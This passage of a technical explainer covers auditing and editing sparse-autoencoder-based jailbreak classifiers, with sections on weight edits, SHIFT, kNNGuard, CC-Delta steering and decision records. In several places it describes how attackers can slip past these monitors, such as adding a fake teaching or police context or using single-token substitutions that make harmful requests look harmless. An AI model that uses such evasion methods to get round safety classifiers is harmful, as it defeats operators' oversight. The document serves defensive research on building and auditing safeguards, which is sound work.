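Zeroing the weight clears the teacher's prompt but lets the disguised attack through. The two prompts score only 0.2 apart, and because they contain the same amount of role-play, no edit to role-play alone can widen that gap. Averaging and capping get all three verdicts right only because they happen to shift the two scores to either side of the threshold. With a cap of 0.2 the disguised attack would pass, and with a cap of 0.6 the classifier would still flag the teacher's prompt. Raising the threshold to 1.8 also gets all three right without any edit, but every other attack that scores between 0 and 1.8 would then get through.

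The combination rule separates the two prompts by a wide margin because only the teacher's has a teaching context, but an attacker can add one. If the disguised prompt also claimed to be for a chemistry class, the original classifier would score it 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1 and flag it. The rule would subtract another 2.2, which lowers the score to −1.1 and lets the prompt pass. Counting role-play only when hazardous chemistry is also present wouldn't help, since the hazardous-chemistry feature is stronger in the teacher's prompt than in the disguised attack.

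### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a fix has not broken something that used to work. For a zeroed weight, the engineer can calculate in advance which verdicts will change. Removing a positive contribution c_j turns a flag into a pass exactly when

0 < s ≤ c_j

Removing a contribution of 2.2 brings the teacher's prompt, which scores 1.7, and the disguised attack, which scores 1.9, below the threshold, but not the open attack, which scores 3.95. Blatantly harmful prompts are poor test cases because their scores stay above the threshold after most edits. The useful test cases are jailbreaks that score just above the threshold and get much of their score from the feature. An engineer who has stored the feature values for a labelled collection of prompts can find these cases with one search, without running the language model again.

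Zeroing a negative weight raises scores instead of lowering them. If the weight of Anthropic's academic formatting feature were zeroed, the new errors would be on harmless prompts that the feature had kept below the threshold.

The test set should include the failures that led to the edit and similar prompts that the engineer had not seen when choosing the edit. It should also include known role-play jailbreaks and plain harmful requests placed inside role-play templates, since an attacker may discover that the classifier no longer treats role-play as a sign of a jailbreak. A few dozen of these prompts are not enough. Even if the edited classifier misses none of 300 jailbreaks that the original caught, the true rate of new misses could still be about 1%.

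An edit that lowers many scores will clear some false positives whichever feature the engineer picks. The engineer can test whether the edit is better than a more lenient threshold by adjusting the edited classifier's threshold until it flags the same share of harmless prompts as the original, then comparing how many jailbreaks each one catches.

Ablating random features is another control. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) does this in experiments on a language model's refusals, and also ablates the features most aligned with refusal. It compares ablation with a push of similar size along a single dense direction at the same layer. An engineer with a jailbreak classifier could zero random features whose contributions are about as large as the role-play feature's. If that removes as many false positives as zeroing the role-play feature does, and misses no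 more jailbreaks, there was no reason to single out that feature.

### Editing a dense probe

A dense probe has no separate weight for role-play, only the implied weight w · d_j. An engineer can subtract the feature's contribution each time the probe runs:

s′ = s − z_j (w · d_j)

This has the same effect as zeroing a weight in a feature classifier, and it changes nothing on prompts where the feature is inactive. But it requires the feature's value, so at least part of the SAE has to run alongside the probe. The extra compute depends on the type of SAE. With JumpReLU, the engineer can compute one feature from its own row of the encoder matrix, which takes about as many multiplications as the probe itself. With TopK, a feature's value depends on whether it ranks among the k largest, so the whole encoder has to run.

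The alternative is to change the probe's weights once, by removing the feature's direction:

w′ = w − (w · d_j) d_j

Since d_j has length 1, w′ · d_j is zero. The edited probe runs as fast as before and doesn't need the SAE. However, the implied weight of every other feature k also changes, unless its direction is perpendicular to d_j:

w′ · d_k = w · d_k − (w · d_j)(d_j · d_k)

Suppose the role-play feature has an implied weight of 1.1, and a feature for claims of official authority has an implied weight of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with role-play. The edit lowers the authority feature's weight to 0.9 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.35. If an attacker pretends to write for the police and the authority feature activates at 2.0, the edit lowers the score by 0.55 × 2.0 = 1.1, even if the role-play feature is inactive. Any part of the error term that lies along the role-play direction d_j also stops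 affecting the score.

The engineer can protect selected features by subtracting only the part of d_j that is perpendicular to their directions, scaled up so that w′ · d_j is still zero. This moves w further from its trained value, so it may affect unprotected features more.

Fomin tried a broader version of this edit, removing from the activations the 16 directions that best identify a prompt's source. Overall performance under LODO testing fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on instructions hidden in emails but fell by 34.4 points on instructions hidden in tool outputs. In ten trials, removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the number of directions removed does not explain the losses. The directions that identified a dataset must also have carried evidence of attacks. Removing a single feature's direction should do less damage, but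 an engineer should test for similarly uneven effects.

### SHIFT

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known experiment in which people chose features to remove from a classifier. They tested their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography.

They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. In this data gender predicts profession perfectly, so the labels don't show whether the classifier should learn gender or profession. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

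SHIFT first finds the features that affect the classifier's accuracy. Marks and colleagues used SAEs on several components in every layer of the language model, and estimated with integrated gradients how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each feature to zero. This gave them 67 features. For each one, they read the passages of general text that activated it most and checked which words the language model would be more or less likely to predict without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

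They then set those 55 features to zero inside the language model and left the classifier's own weights unchanged. An optional last step is to train the edited classifier further on the same biased biographies.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
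| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would agree with it about 50% of the time. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier gets wrong most often.

SHIFT closed about 86% of the gap in profession accuracy between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data, without using balanced labels. For comparison, Marks and colleagues removed the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender predictions in the balanced data. This gave the same profession accuracy as removing the features people had picked by reading, but lower accuracy on the worst group. They could not apply SHIFT to individual neurons because almost none were interpretable.

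Even here, some retraining helped, adding 4.6 points of profession accuracy and 13 points on the worst group. The training data was still biased, but agreement with gender did not go back up, presumably because the features that encoded gender stayed at zero.

The main objection to the experiment is that the task was too easy, because gender in these biographies shows up in single words such as "she" and "Mrs". Other researchers later ablated only the ten chosen features directly after the embedding layer, where the language model has not yet combined any words with their context. Profession accuracy was 85.6% overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 features gave 84% and 58.5%. The researchers also showed that an SAE wasn't needed. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on an early layer, which reached 93.7%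 overall and 89.2% on the worst group.

These results greatly weaken SHIFT's success as evidence about jailbreak classifiers, though they don't show that SHIFT fails. If a classifier relies on email disclaimers, an engineer can probably strip them from the text, as the researchers did with pronouns. Role-play has no fixed vocabulary to strip, so testing SHIFT on a cue of that kind would be far more informative.

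SHIFT also has a practical drawback when the classifier is a probe on the guarded model's own activations, because setting features to zero inside that model would change what it writes. To avoid this, the operator would have to run the model a second time just for the classifier.

### Removing shortcuts from jailbreak classifiers

Results for jailbreak classifiers are much weaker. Fomin ablated the 14 shortcut features he identified on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average AUC went from 0.867 to 0.866. Individual datasets changed more. One gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. On Gemma-3-27B, he zeroed 22 shortcut features and gained 0.7 points under LODO. For comparison, the gap between cross-validation and LODO was about 8 points on both language models. He calls the Gemma ablation the only one of the seven remedies he tried that had a consistent positive effect. The others included giving small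 datasets more weight and training against a second model that predicted each prompt's source.

The Llama result depends partly on how AUC was calculated. The main text calls it a pooled AUC, but the appendix describes an average of separate AUCs, one for each dataset that contains both malicious and harmless prompts. If a shortcut feature fires on every prompt in one dataset and adds 1.5 to each score, removing it lowers all those scores equally, so the ranking within the dataset and its AUC stay the same. The number of prompts above the threshold could still change a lot. Six of the 14 shortcuts came from Mosscap, which isn't included in the average because it contains only malicious prompts.

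He also removed shortcuts only from among the 50 features with the largest weights. By the same criterion, about 86 of the top 200 features are shortcuts, so more than 70 remained.

Bricken and colleagues set their academic formatting feature to zero and retrained the classifier. It did worse on most of their datasets and about the same on the "human" set. They found the drop unsurprising. Removing a shortcut will lower scores on a test set that shares it with the training data, even if the new classifier would do better on real requests. The result on the "human" set is more relevant, but they do not report repeating the attack in which formatting instructions hid 900 harmful prompts, which would have been the most direct test.

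### Redundancy

Fomin attributes his result on Llama to redundancy. When he removed the shortcuts, other features still provided much the same information.

Suppose ten features all fire on the layout of an email, and each adds 0.3 to the score. An auditor notices one of them, and an engineer sets its weight to zero. The email layout still adds 2.7, down from 3.0, so almost no verdicts change. If the engineer then retrains the classifier without that feature, the contributions of the other nine can each rise to about 0.33 and bring the total back to 3.0, because the training data that led it to use email layout has not changed.

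The penalty used in the original training affects how redundant the weights are. An L2 penalty, which Fomin used, spreads weight over features that fire together. Splitting a weight of 3.0 equally among ten identical features gives the same score but cuts the sum of squares from 9 to 0.9. Under an L1 penalty, zeroing the one feature that holds most of the weight has a large immediate effect, but retraining can move that weight to another feature.

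This also helps explain why SHIFT worked. Marks and colleagues removed 55 of the 67 features that mattered, which left little information about gender for further training to use.

An engineer should therefore remove related features as a group and check how much information about the shortcut remains. One way to check is to train a small test classifier to predict the shortcut from the remaining features, for example whether a prompt is laid out like an email. If the test classifier is still right nearly every time, the jailbreak classifier can probably still use the layout too. Removing a larger group also deletes more evidence of real attacks, so it requires a larger regression test.

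Another option is to exclude features before training. *ConceptGuard* filters out "junk" features, then fits its linear classifier on the rest. Deleting features after training would leave behind weights that had been balanced against the deleted ones, and filtering first avoids this. However, the classifier can still give a large weight to a shortcut that passes the filter.

### When an edit is better than refitting

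If an engineer has a linear classifier's training data and a few thousand well-labelled failures, retraining the classifier will usually be better than correcting it without retraining. Fomin reports that each of his refits took only minutes. The engineer could add the false positives as harmless examples and fit all the weights again. This could lower the weight on role-play, raise the one on hazardous chemistry and move the constant, all at once.

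Retraining may not correct a failure when only five examples of it are available. Among 100,000 training prompts, five new ones barely change the weights. Counting each of them a thousand times would change the weights, but the classifier might learn an accidental detail, such as the word "ammonia" if all five prompts contain it. An engineer can instead edit the weight on the role-play feature, using outside knowledge that role-play is common in harmless lessons. That judgement may be wrong, and five examples can't test it, so the regression test needs many more prompts than the edit does.

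Retraining in minutes is also realistic only for a small classifier on stored activations, and labeling can cost more than computing. According to *NExT-Guard*, developers of guard models that check text during generation must label their data and train again whenever the safety policy changes. An edit could serve until the retrained model is ready, but the engineer would have to ablate features inside the guard model, as in SHIFT, and keep the SAE running while the edit is in place.

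Some organisations also need to approve each change to a safeguard. A reviewer can discuss, log and reverse a single change, such as reducing the weight of the role-play feature from 1.1 to zero. A refit may change thousands of weights slightly, and a reviewer would learn very little from a list of them. However, the short description of a single change can create false confidence if the feature's label is wrong or similar features remain in the classifier. The reviewer should see which verdicts changed as well as the changed weight.

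An outside auditor who has the classifier's weights but not its training data cannot refit the classifier in the same way, so an edit may be the only correction available.

### Correcting a classifier with examples

Some classifiers have no trained weights to refit. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) stores the activations of 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts and compares each new prompt with them. An operator corrects the classifier by adding, removing or relabeling examples.

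At each of several layers, kNNGuard finds the k stored prompts whose activations are closest to those of the new prompt. They vote on its label, and closer examples count more:

s = Σ (y_i / d_i) / Σ (1 / d_i)

Here y_i is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one, and d_i is the example's cosine distance from the new prompt. kNNGuard then combines the layers, giving more weight to those that separate the two classes best. It also runs a similar vote on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate text model, and favours whichever vote is more decisive.

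Suppose k is 3 and the teacher's prompt has two unsafe neighbours at distances of 0.20 and 0.25 and a safe one at 0.40. The score is (5 + 4) / (5 + 4 + 2.5) = 0.78. The operator adds a similar harmless lesson at a distance of 0.10, which replaces the old safe neighbour. The score falls to 9 / (10 + 5 + 4) = 0.47, and the prompt passes if the threshold is 0.5. The operator does not need to identify role-play as the cause. But a disguised attack at the same distances from these examples would pass too, so this correction needs the same regression test as zeroing a weight.

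In *kNNGuard* (2026), Mindgard, the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports that building the 100-prompt bank took 7.95 seconds, compared with 6.97 hours to fine-tune the same language model. Much of that difference is due to the bank's small size, but building one with 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, still about 60 times faster than fine-tuning. Mindgard reports an average F1 of 87.4% over six domains, with 95% to 99% on the three that test whether a prompt is on topic for coding or medicine. If the 87.4% is a simple average, the three domains for general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection averaged only about 77%.

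An independent audit found a failure that new examples could fix. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard on harmful content with two language models of about four billion parameters. When all the stored prompts were short, the activation vote had an average AUC of 0.742 on short prompts but only 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. The activation at the last token changes systematically with prompt length, so long prompts end up far from every short example, whatever they contain. Ronchetti added a second bank of long examples and used it only for longer prompts. This raised the AUC on long prompts to 0.722 and did not change results on short prompts. With the sentence embeddings included, the AUC on long prompts rose from 0.721 to 0.886.

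This failure happened because kNNGuard had no suitable examples to compare inputs with, not because it relied on one wrong concept, so zeroing a feature would probably not have fixed it. Adding examples requires labels, but developers don't need to know why the classifier failed. They do need a hypothesis about the cause to edit a feature, though they can start with very few labels.

### Steering the language model instead

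A user who gets a refusal may not know whether a classifier blocked the prompt or the language model declined to answer. If the model declined, editing the classifier can't help, but steering the model with SAE features might.

*Single Feature Tips the Balance* addresses over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It reports that changing one SAE feature reduced over-refusals while maintaining safety and general ability, and that this worked better than earlier methods based on dense directions.

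*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) increased features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it resist jailbreaks. Stronger settings made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but also more safe ones, and lowered its scores on standard benchmarks. Performance fell even on safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal, and the paper suggests that the features involved are entangled with the model's general abilities. Zeroing a weight in a separate classifier doesn't risk degrading the model, because it affects only which prompts and replies the operator blocks.

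## What an auditor can conclude from the features

Suppose an auditor writes that a classifier flagged the chemistry teacher's prompt "because of role-play". The auditor may mean only that a feature labelled "role-play" was active, or that the classifier tends to flag harmless prompts that contain role-play. These claims need very different evidence. The table lists five possible claims from weakest to strongest, using the invented numbers from the teacher's prompt:

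| Claim | Test | Result for the teacher's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fired | Run the same language model and SAE on the prompt again | Its value peaks at 2.0, on "inspector" |
| Its label is right | Try new texts that fit the label and near-misses that don't | Unknown without other texts |
| It contributed to the score | Multiply its value by its weight | +2.2 |
| Without it, the decision would have differed | Remove it and compute the score again | The score falls from 1.7 to −0.5, and the prompt passes |
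| The classifier behaves this way in general | Add and remove role-play in many new prompts and count the changed verdicts | Unknown without other prompts |

### What each claim needs

An auditor can rerun the SAE on the prompt to confirm that the feature fired, but the result applies only to that SAE and that prompt. It doesn't show that the feature tracks role-play or that the classifier used it.

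Passing a standard label test is fairly weak evidence that a label is right. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applied SAEs to data on clinical trials, ran label tests on both SAE features and random directions in activation space. On the standard test, 46% of SAE features passed, but so did 20% of random directions. On a harder test, 25% of features and 4% of random directions passed, so passing it is stronger evidence. An auditor can include random directions as a control in any label test.

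In a linear classifier, a feature's contribution to the score can be calculated without knowing what the feature represents. "Feature 4,211 added 2.2 to the score" can be true even if "role-play added 2.2 to the score" is false, so proving a stronger claim in the table doesn't prove all the weaker ones. A correct label also doesn't prove that the feature contributed to the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) points out that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on what a language model writes.

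Setting the feature to zero tests only whether the classifier would pass the prompt without that feature. Before the auditor can tell the teacher that the prompt would have passed without the role-play, someone has to remove the role-play from the prompt and run the classifier again.

A negative result is harder to interpret. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the small language model GPT-2, removed a single feature in one layer and did not find the expected effect. The paper concludes that this rules out only the simplest causal explanation, since several features or an earlier layer could still be responsible.

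To support a general claim, an auditor has to test many prompts and describe the kind of prompt the claim covers. Suppose an auditor removes the role-play from 200 harmless prompts that the classifier flagged, and 60 of them then pass. Role-play was necessary for about 30% of these false positives, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Fomin found that classifiers can behave very differently on prompts from different sources, so this result may not hold for prompts from other sources.

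### Jailbreak features that responded to position

An intervention can work well even when the explanation for it is wrong. The clearest example is CC-Delta, a defence that Assogba and colleagues presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. It shifts selected SAE features to steer a language model towards refusing jailbreaks.

To select the features, the researchers used 2,020 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was a plain harmful request, and the other contained the same request inside one of five jailbreak templates. They compared the features only on the tokens of the request itself, which appear in both prompts:

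d_j = (average z_j on the request alone) − (average z_j on the same tokens inside the template)

The researchers discarded features that shifted in more than 95% of the pairs, because such shifts probably reflected the templates' style. They used a statistical test to select the features that shifted consistently in one direction, and ranked these by their median shift divided by its standard deviation. To steer the model, they multiplied the average shifts of the top-ranked features by an adjustable strength and added the result to the model's activations.

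The defence worked on all four models. Two automated graders scored how harmful the responses were, and the safety score is 100 minus their average. These are the best scores when no measure of general usefulness was allowed to fall by more than 10 points:

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Steering with a dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
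| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 |

CC-Delta also helped against attacks that the researchers did not use to select features. One was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target model's answers. Against PAIR, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17.3 to 32.0, while dense steering raised it to 18.3. Assogba and colleagues took this as evidence that the features were "tied to the jailbreak mechanism rather than surface-level formatting".

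Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from Llama. Of the 25 features they selected, 21 fired almost exclusively on the first token of the plain request. The selection finds such features because a plain request starts at the first position, while the same words come later inside a template. A feature that fires only at the first position therefore stops firing on the request once it is wrapped, whatever the request or the template contains.

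Features that activate at the first token can't be detecting harmful intent, because the language model has by then processed only that token, which might be "Explain" or "Write".

Lin and colleagues then steered the model with different groups of features. They used 404 harmful requests, both plain and inside an unfamiliar attack that presents the request as the last entry in a list of examples in JSON, a data format. They tuned the strength separately for each group. The table gives the share of attacks or plain requests that the model successfully resisted:

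| Steering | Length of the added vector | Unfamiliar attack | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% | 96.3% |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| The 21 position features | 2.04 | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| The other 4 features | 2.40 | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% | 94.3% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% | 96.6% |

All of the improvement came from the 21 position features and none from the four that depended on content. A random vector as long as the vector for all 25 features achieved about 70% of their gain, so much of the benefit may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The position features still did far better than a random vector of the same length, so their direction matters, but Lin and colleagues don't explain why that direction makes the model refuse.

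They tested only one unfamiliar attack, and their model was not among the original four. The position features may matter less on the original four models, or against attacks such as PAIR. But the list of top features that Assogba and colleagues published for Llama-3.1-8B shows possible signs of the same problem. The labels include music artists, healthy drinks and Java classes. On plain harmful requests, the features ranked second to twelfth all have average values between 10.8 and 11.1, and only one of them ever fired inside the templates. Features for unrelated concepts would probably not have such similar averages unless something common to the prompts, such as the first position, activated them. Assogba and colleagues warned that the individual features were hard to interpret as explanations.

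An auditor can avoid this mistake by adding a third version of each prompt, in which the request follows harmless text of the same length as the jailbreak template. If a feature shifts just as much in this version, it responds to position or length rather than to the jailbreak. The steering results alone could not reveal this, because changing a feature can change the model's behaviour even if the feature's label is wrong.

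### Measuring how much context a feature depends on

Lin and colleagues identified the position features with a measure they call feature nonlocality. It shows whether a feature's value depends on a few tokens or on many. Suppose feature j fires on token T. The first step is to measure how strongly its value responds to a small change in each token t up to that point:

J(t) = ‖∂z_j(T) / ∂x_t‖²

Here x_t is the vector that represents token t at the model's input. Dividing by the total turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

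p(t) = J(t) / Σ_u J(u)

The nonlocality is the entropy of the shares, in bits:

H = −Σ_t p(t) · log₂ p(t)

If a single token has all the influence, H is 0. If four tokens have equal influence, H is 2, and if their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H is 1.75. 2^H is roughly the number of tokens the feature depends on. In most experiments, the researchers averaged H over a feature's 32 strongest activations, each with up to 128 tokens of context, so the highest possible value was 7 bits.

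In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" has an H of 0.98, or about two tokens. A feature labelled as conditional language and expressions of uncertainty has an H of 5.09, or about 34 tokens. Another feature has nearly the same label, "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", but its H is only 1.44, or about three tokens. An auditor who relied on the labels would expect the two conditional-language features to behave alike.

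To check the measure, Lin and colleagues took 100 features that fire mainly on reasoning and inserted the words that usually activate them into unrelated passages. Some features fired on the words alone, while others needed the right context. In 73% to 84% of pairs with one feature of each kind, depending on the layer and SAE, the context-dependent feature had the higher H. The measure is therefore useful for sorting many features but can easily be wrong about any one of them. It correlated only weakly (0.27) with whether a feature kept firing after the text was paraphrased.

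For the 21 position features, the measure provides no information beyond the fact that they fire on the first token. With only one token available, that token's share is 1 and H is zero by definition. A simple count of where each feature fires would also have found them.

A high H doesn't show that a feature represents an abstract idea either. A feature that responds to the brackets and quotation marks of a JSON list could depend on dozens of tokens and still track only formatting. H is also computed from gradients, so, like gradient times activation, it can miss a token whose influence has levelled off.

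The values depend on the layer, the amount of context and the type of text. Separate rankings of the features on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.92 for Gemma-2-2B, but at only 0.40 to 0.61 on average for Llama-3-8B. An auditor should therefore compare features only within the same layer and on the same kind of text.

### Small changes that alter the active features

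An explanation should not change completely because of one irrelevant word. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with attacks that replaced one token of a text or added one at the end, using gradients to find the token that would change the features most. Some attacks were meant to switch a particular feature on or off. Others were meant to make a text's features resemble those of an unrelated text, for example to make a harmful request look harmless.

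They chose 200 pairs of texts for each combination of dataset, language model and SAE. To measure resemblance, they compared the k most active features of the two texts:

overlap = (number of features on both lists) / k

In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between two unrelated texts. The researchers report that such attacks worked in most of the settings they tested and hardly changed the language model's own activations. They conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

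A small change in activations can cause a large change in features because an SAE has sharp cut-offs. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.0 and the encoder computes 0.99 for it, the feature's value is zero. If a new word raises the encoder's result to 1.01, the feature's value jumps to 1.01. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values, so a small change can swap the features ranked k and k+1, setting one to zero and making the other active.

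This means that an SAE's explanation of a dense probe's decision can change even when the decision stays the same. In a feature classifier, the decision can change too. But the overlap counts a barely active feature as much as a very active one. A prompt could lose half the features on its list with little change in its score if the lost features had small values or small weights. An auditor should therefore measure how much the features' contributions to the score changed, as well as how many features on the list changed.

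Li and colleagues also examined features only at the last token, after adding a short phrase to prompt the model for the sentence's topic. The results may differ for a classifier that uses maximum pooling, because a token added at the end can't lower a feature's earlier value. The attack also requires gradients from the language model and the SAE, which outsiders can compute only if both are public or close copies exist. A simpler first test for auditors is to replace ordinary words with synonyms and check whether the largest contributions stay the same.

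### SAEs that learn different features

Delisle and Tan's results showed that the features in an explanation also depend on which SAE the auditor uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

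Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and larger SAEs were less stable than smaller ones.

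Unshared features can still be meaningful. One fired on definite articles and other common words in formal and legal text, and its label scored 0.91 on a detection test. Its closest partner in the other SAE fired on punctuation and short linking words. A good label score therefore doesn't show that another SAE would contain the same feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

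An auditor who finds no SAE feature for encoded text can't conclude that a dense probe ignores such text, because another SAE might have a feature for it.

An auditor can use a second SAE to check an explanation of a dense probe's score, because changing the SAE changes how the score is divided among features but not the score itself. Suppose a role-play feature contributes +2.2 under one SAE, while under another, a feature for fictional characters contributes +1.3 and one for instructions to act as someone contributes +0.8. The features differ, but the totals of +2.2 and +2.1 support the same explanation. If all the features related to role-play in the second SAE contributed only +0.3, the explanation would depend on the choice of SAE. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* similarly distinguishes an effect that recurs across random seeds from a top feature that recurs.

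The two SAEs should have different starting weights. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection, so agreement between two of those SAEs would be weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained ones.

This check doesn't work the same way for a feature classifier. Its weights apply to the features of one SAE, so a different SAE requires a new classifier, which may make different decisions.

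### Combinations of features

Inspecting features one at a time can miss effects that depend on two of them. A request about bleach may be harmless, and so may one about ammonia, while a request to combine them may not be. To test for such an interaction, an auditor can compute the score with both features, with each one alone and with neither:

interaction = s(both) − s(only A) − s(only B) + s(neither)

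Suppose a guard model gives a score of 1.2 when both features are present, −1.5 and −1.4 when only one is present, and −2.0 when neither is. The interaction is 1.2 + 1.5 + 1.4 − 2.0 = 2.1. Each feature alone raises the score by only 0.5 or 0.6, but together they raise it by 3.2. A linear feature classifier always has an interaction of zero, so the test is useful for guard models, decision trees and classifiers to which an engineer has added combination rules. With 100 active features there are 4,950 pairs, so the auditor has to choose which ones to test.

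A linear classifier can still respond to a combination of concepts if the SAE has a separate feature for it. Standard SAEs can't represent combinations directly because their decoder only adds features together. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms that multiply features, including one that combines "coffee" and "star" and corresponds to text about Starbucks. The strength of these terms had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often their features fired together, so counting co-occurrences would not have revealed them.

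Tests of individual features also fail to detect absorption, as *DECODE* (2026) notes.

### A useful record of a decision

An outside reviewer can check these claims only if the operator has saved enough information. Suppose an engineer capped the role-play contribution at 0.4 after the teacher complained. A record of the decision might contain the following, again with invented numbers:

| Item | What to record | What it allows a reviewer to check |
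|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, including any tags that the chat software adds | Whether the same features fire |
| Language model | Exact version, layer and numerical precision | Whether the activations are the same |
| SAE | Release, identifier and a checksum of the file | Whether the features are the same |
| Labels | Version, author or explainer, and test results | Whether the labels fit new texts |
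| Classifier | Version, weights, constant, pooling method and threshold | Whether the score is right |
| Contributions | Role-play +2.2, hazardous chemistry +1.8, request for steps +0.5, teaching context −0.8 | Whether they and the constant of −2.0 add up to 1.7 |
| Error term | Its share of the score, if a dense probe made the decision | How much of the score has no named cause |
| Edits | Who capped role-play at 0.4, when and why; new score −0.1 | Which verdicts the edit changed |
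| Regression tests | 41 of 200 false positives cleared; 3 of 1,000 attacks newly missed | Whether the edit did more good than harm |

The contributions should cover every active feature, not only the largest. Fomin lists only ten features for his ARIA prompt, so nobody could check the prompt's score from that list.

Assogba and colleagues give a good example of how to identify SAEs. For each language model, they list the layer and the SAE's type, size, exact release and identifier. The layer alone would not be enough, since they also compared 13 SAEs at a single layer. The identifiers also show that they used an SAE made for the base model with the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, but one made for the chat model with Gemma-2-9B.

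*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can tamper with an SAE, so a reviewer should check a downloaded SAE's checksum against one from a trusted source.

A second run may not produce exactly the same numbers, even with the same files. Lin and colleagues saved the random seeds for all their experiments, but warn that results can differ slightly on other graphics hardware or when prompts are batched differently. The record should therefore state how large a difference is acceptable. Features close to their thresholds need special care, because a tiny difference can switch them on or off.

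How much a reviewer can check also depends on access. A reviewer with only the record can add up the contributions. With the classifier's weights, the reviewer can also repeat an edit and test it on stored feature values. To confirm that those values came from the prompt, the reviewer has to run the language model and the SAE, which an outsider can't do if the model is closed. To repeat the regression tests, the reviewer also needs the test prompts, and an operator may be unwilling to publish a collection of working jailbreaks.

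### A written reason from a language-model judge

An operator could instead ask a general-purpose language model to judge each prompt and write a reason. For the teacher's prompt, the model might write, "The user asks for role-play, but wants safety information for a class. Allow." The teacher could understand this reason immediately, and a reviewer could compare it with the operator's policy. A list of feature contributions shows how the classifier reached its score but doesn't show whether the verdict was right.

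| What a reviewer wants to do | With a record of features | With a judge's written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Get the same verdict again | Compute the score from the stored values and weights | Run the same version of the judge on the same prompt and instructions |
| Check that the stated causes produced the verdict | Add up the contributions and the error term's share | Not possible from the text alone |
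| Find out what would change the verdict | Remove a feature, or edit the prompt and rerun the classifier | Edit the prompt and rerun the judge |
| Decide whether the verdict was right | Read the prompt and the policy | Read the prompt and the policy, with the judge's argument as a guide |

The judge model generates its reason as text, which may leave out the real cause of the verdict. A reviewer can test the reason by changing the prompt. Suppose the judge blocks the teacher's prompt and cites dangerous chemicals. If it still blocks the prompt after the reviewer replaces bleach and ammonia with flour and water, the chemicals were not necessary for the verdict. The same test works on a feature classifier, where the reviewer can also check whether the feature labelled "hazardous chemistry" switches off as expected.

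To make a judge's decision reproducible, the operator has to save the model version, the full instructions, the prompt and the settings that control randomness. Even then, a rerun may produce different wording, or a different verdict in a borderline case, so the reviewer should run the judge several times. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may withdraw that version, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the decision. A reviewer who has the stored feature values and the classifier's weights can recompute the classifier's score years later, even if the language model that produced the activations is no longer available.
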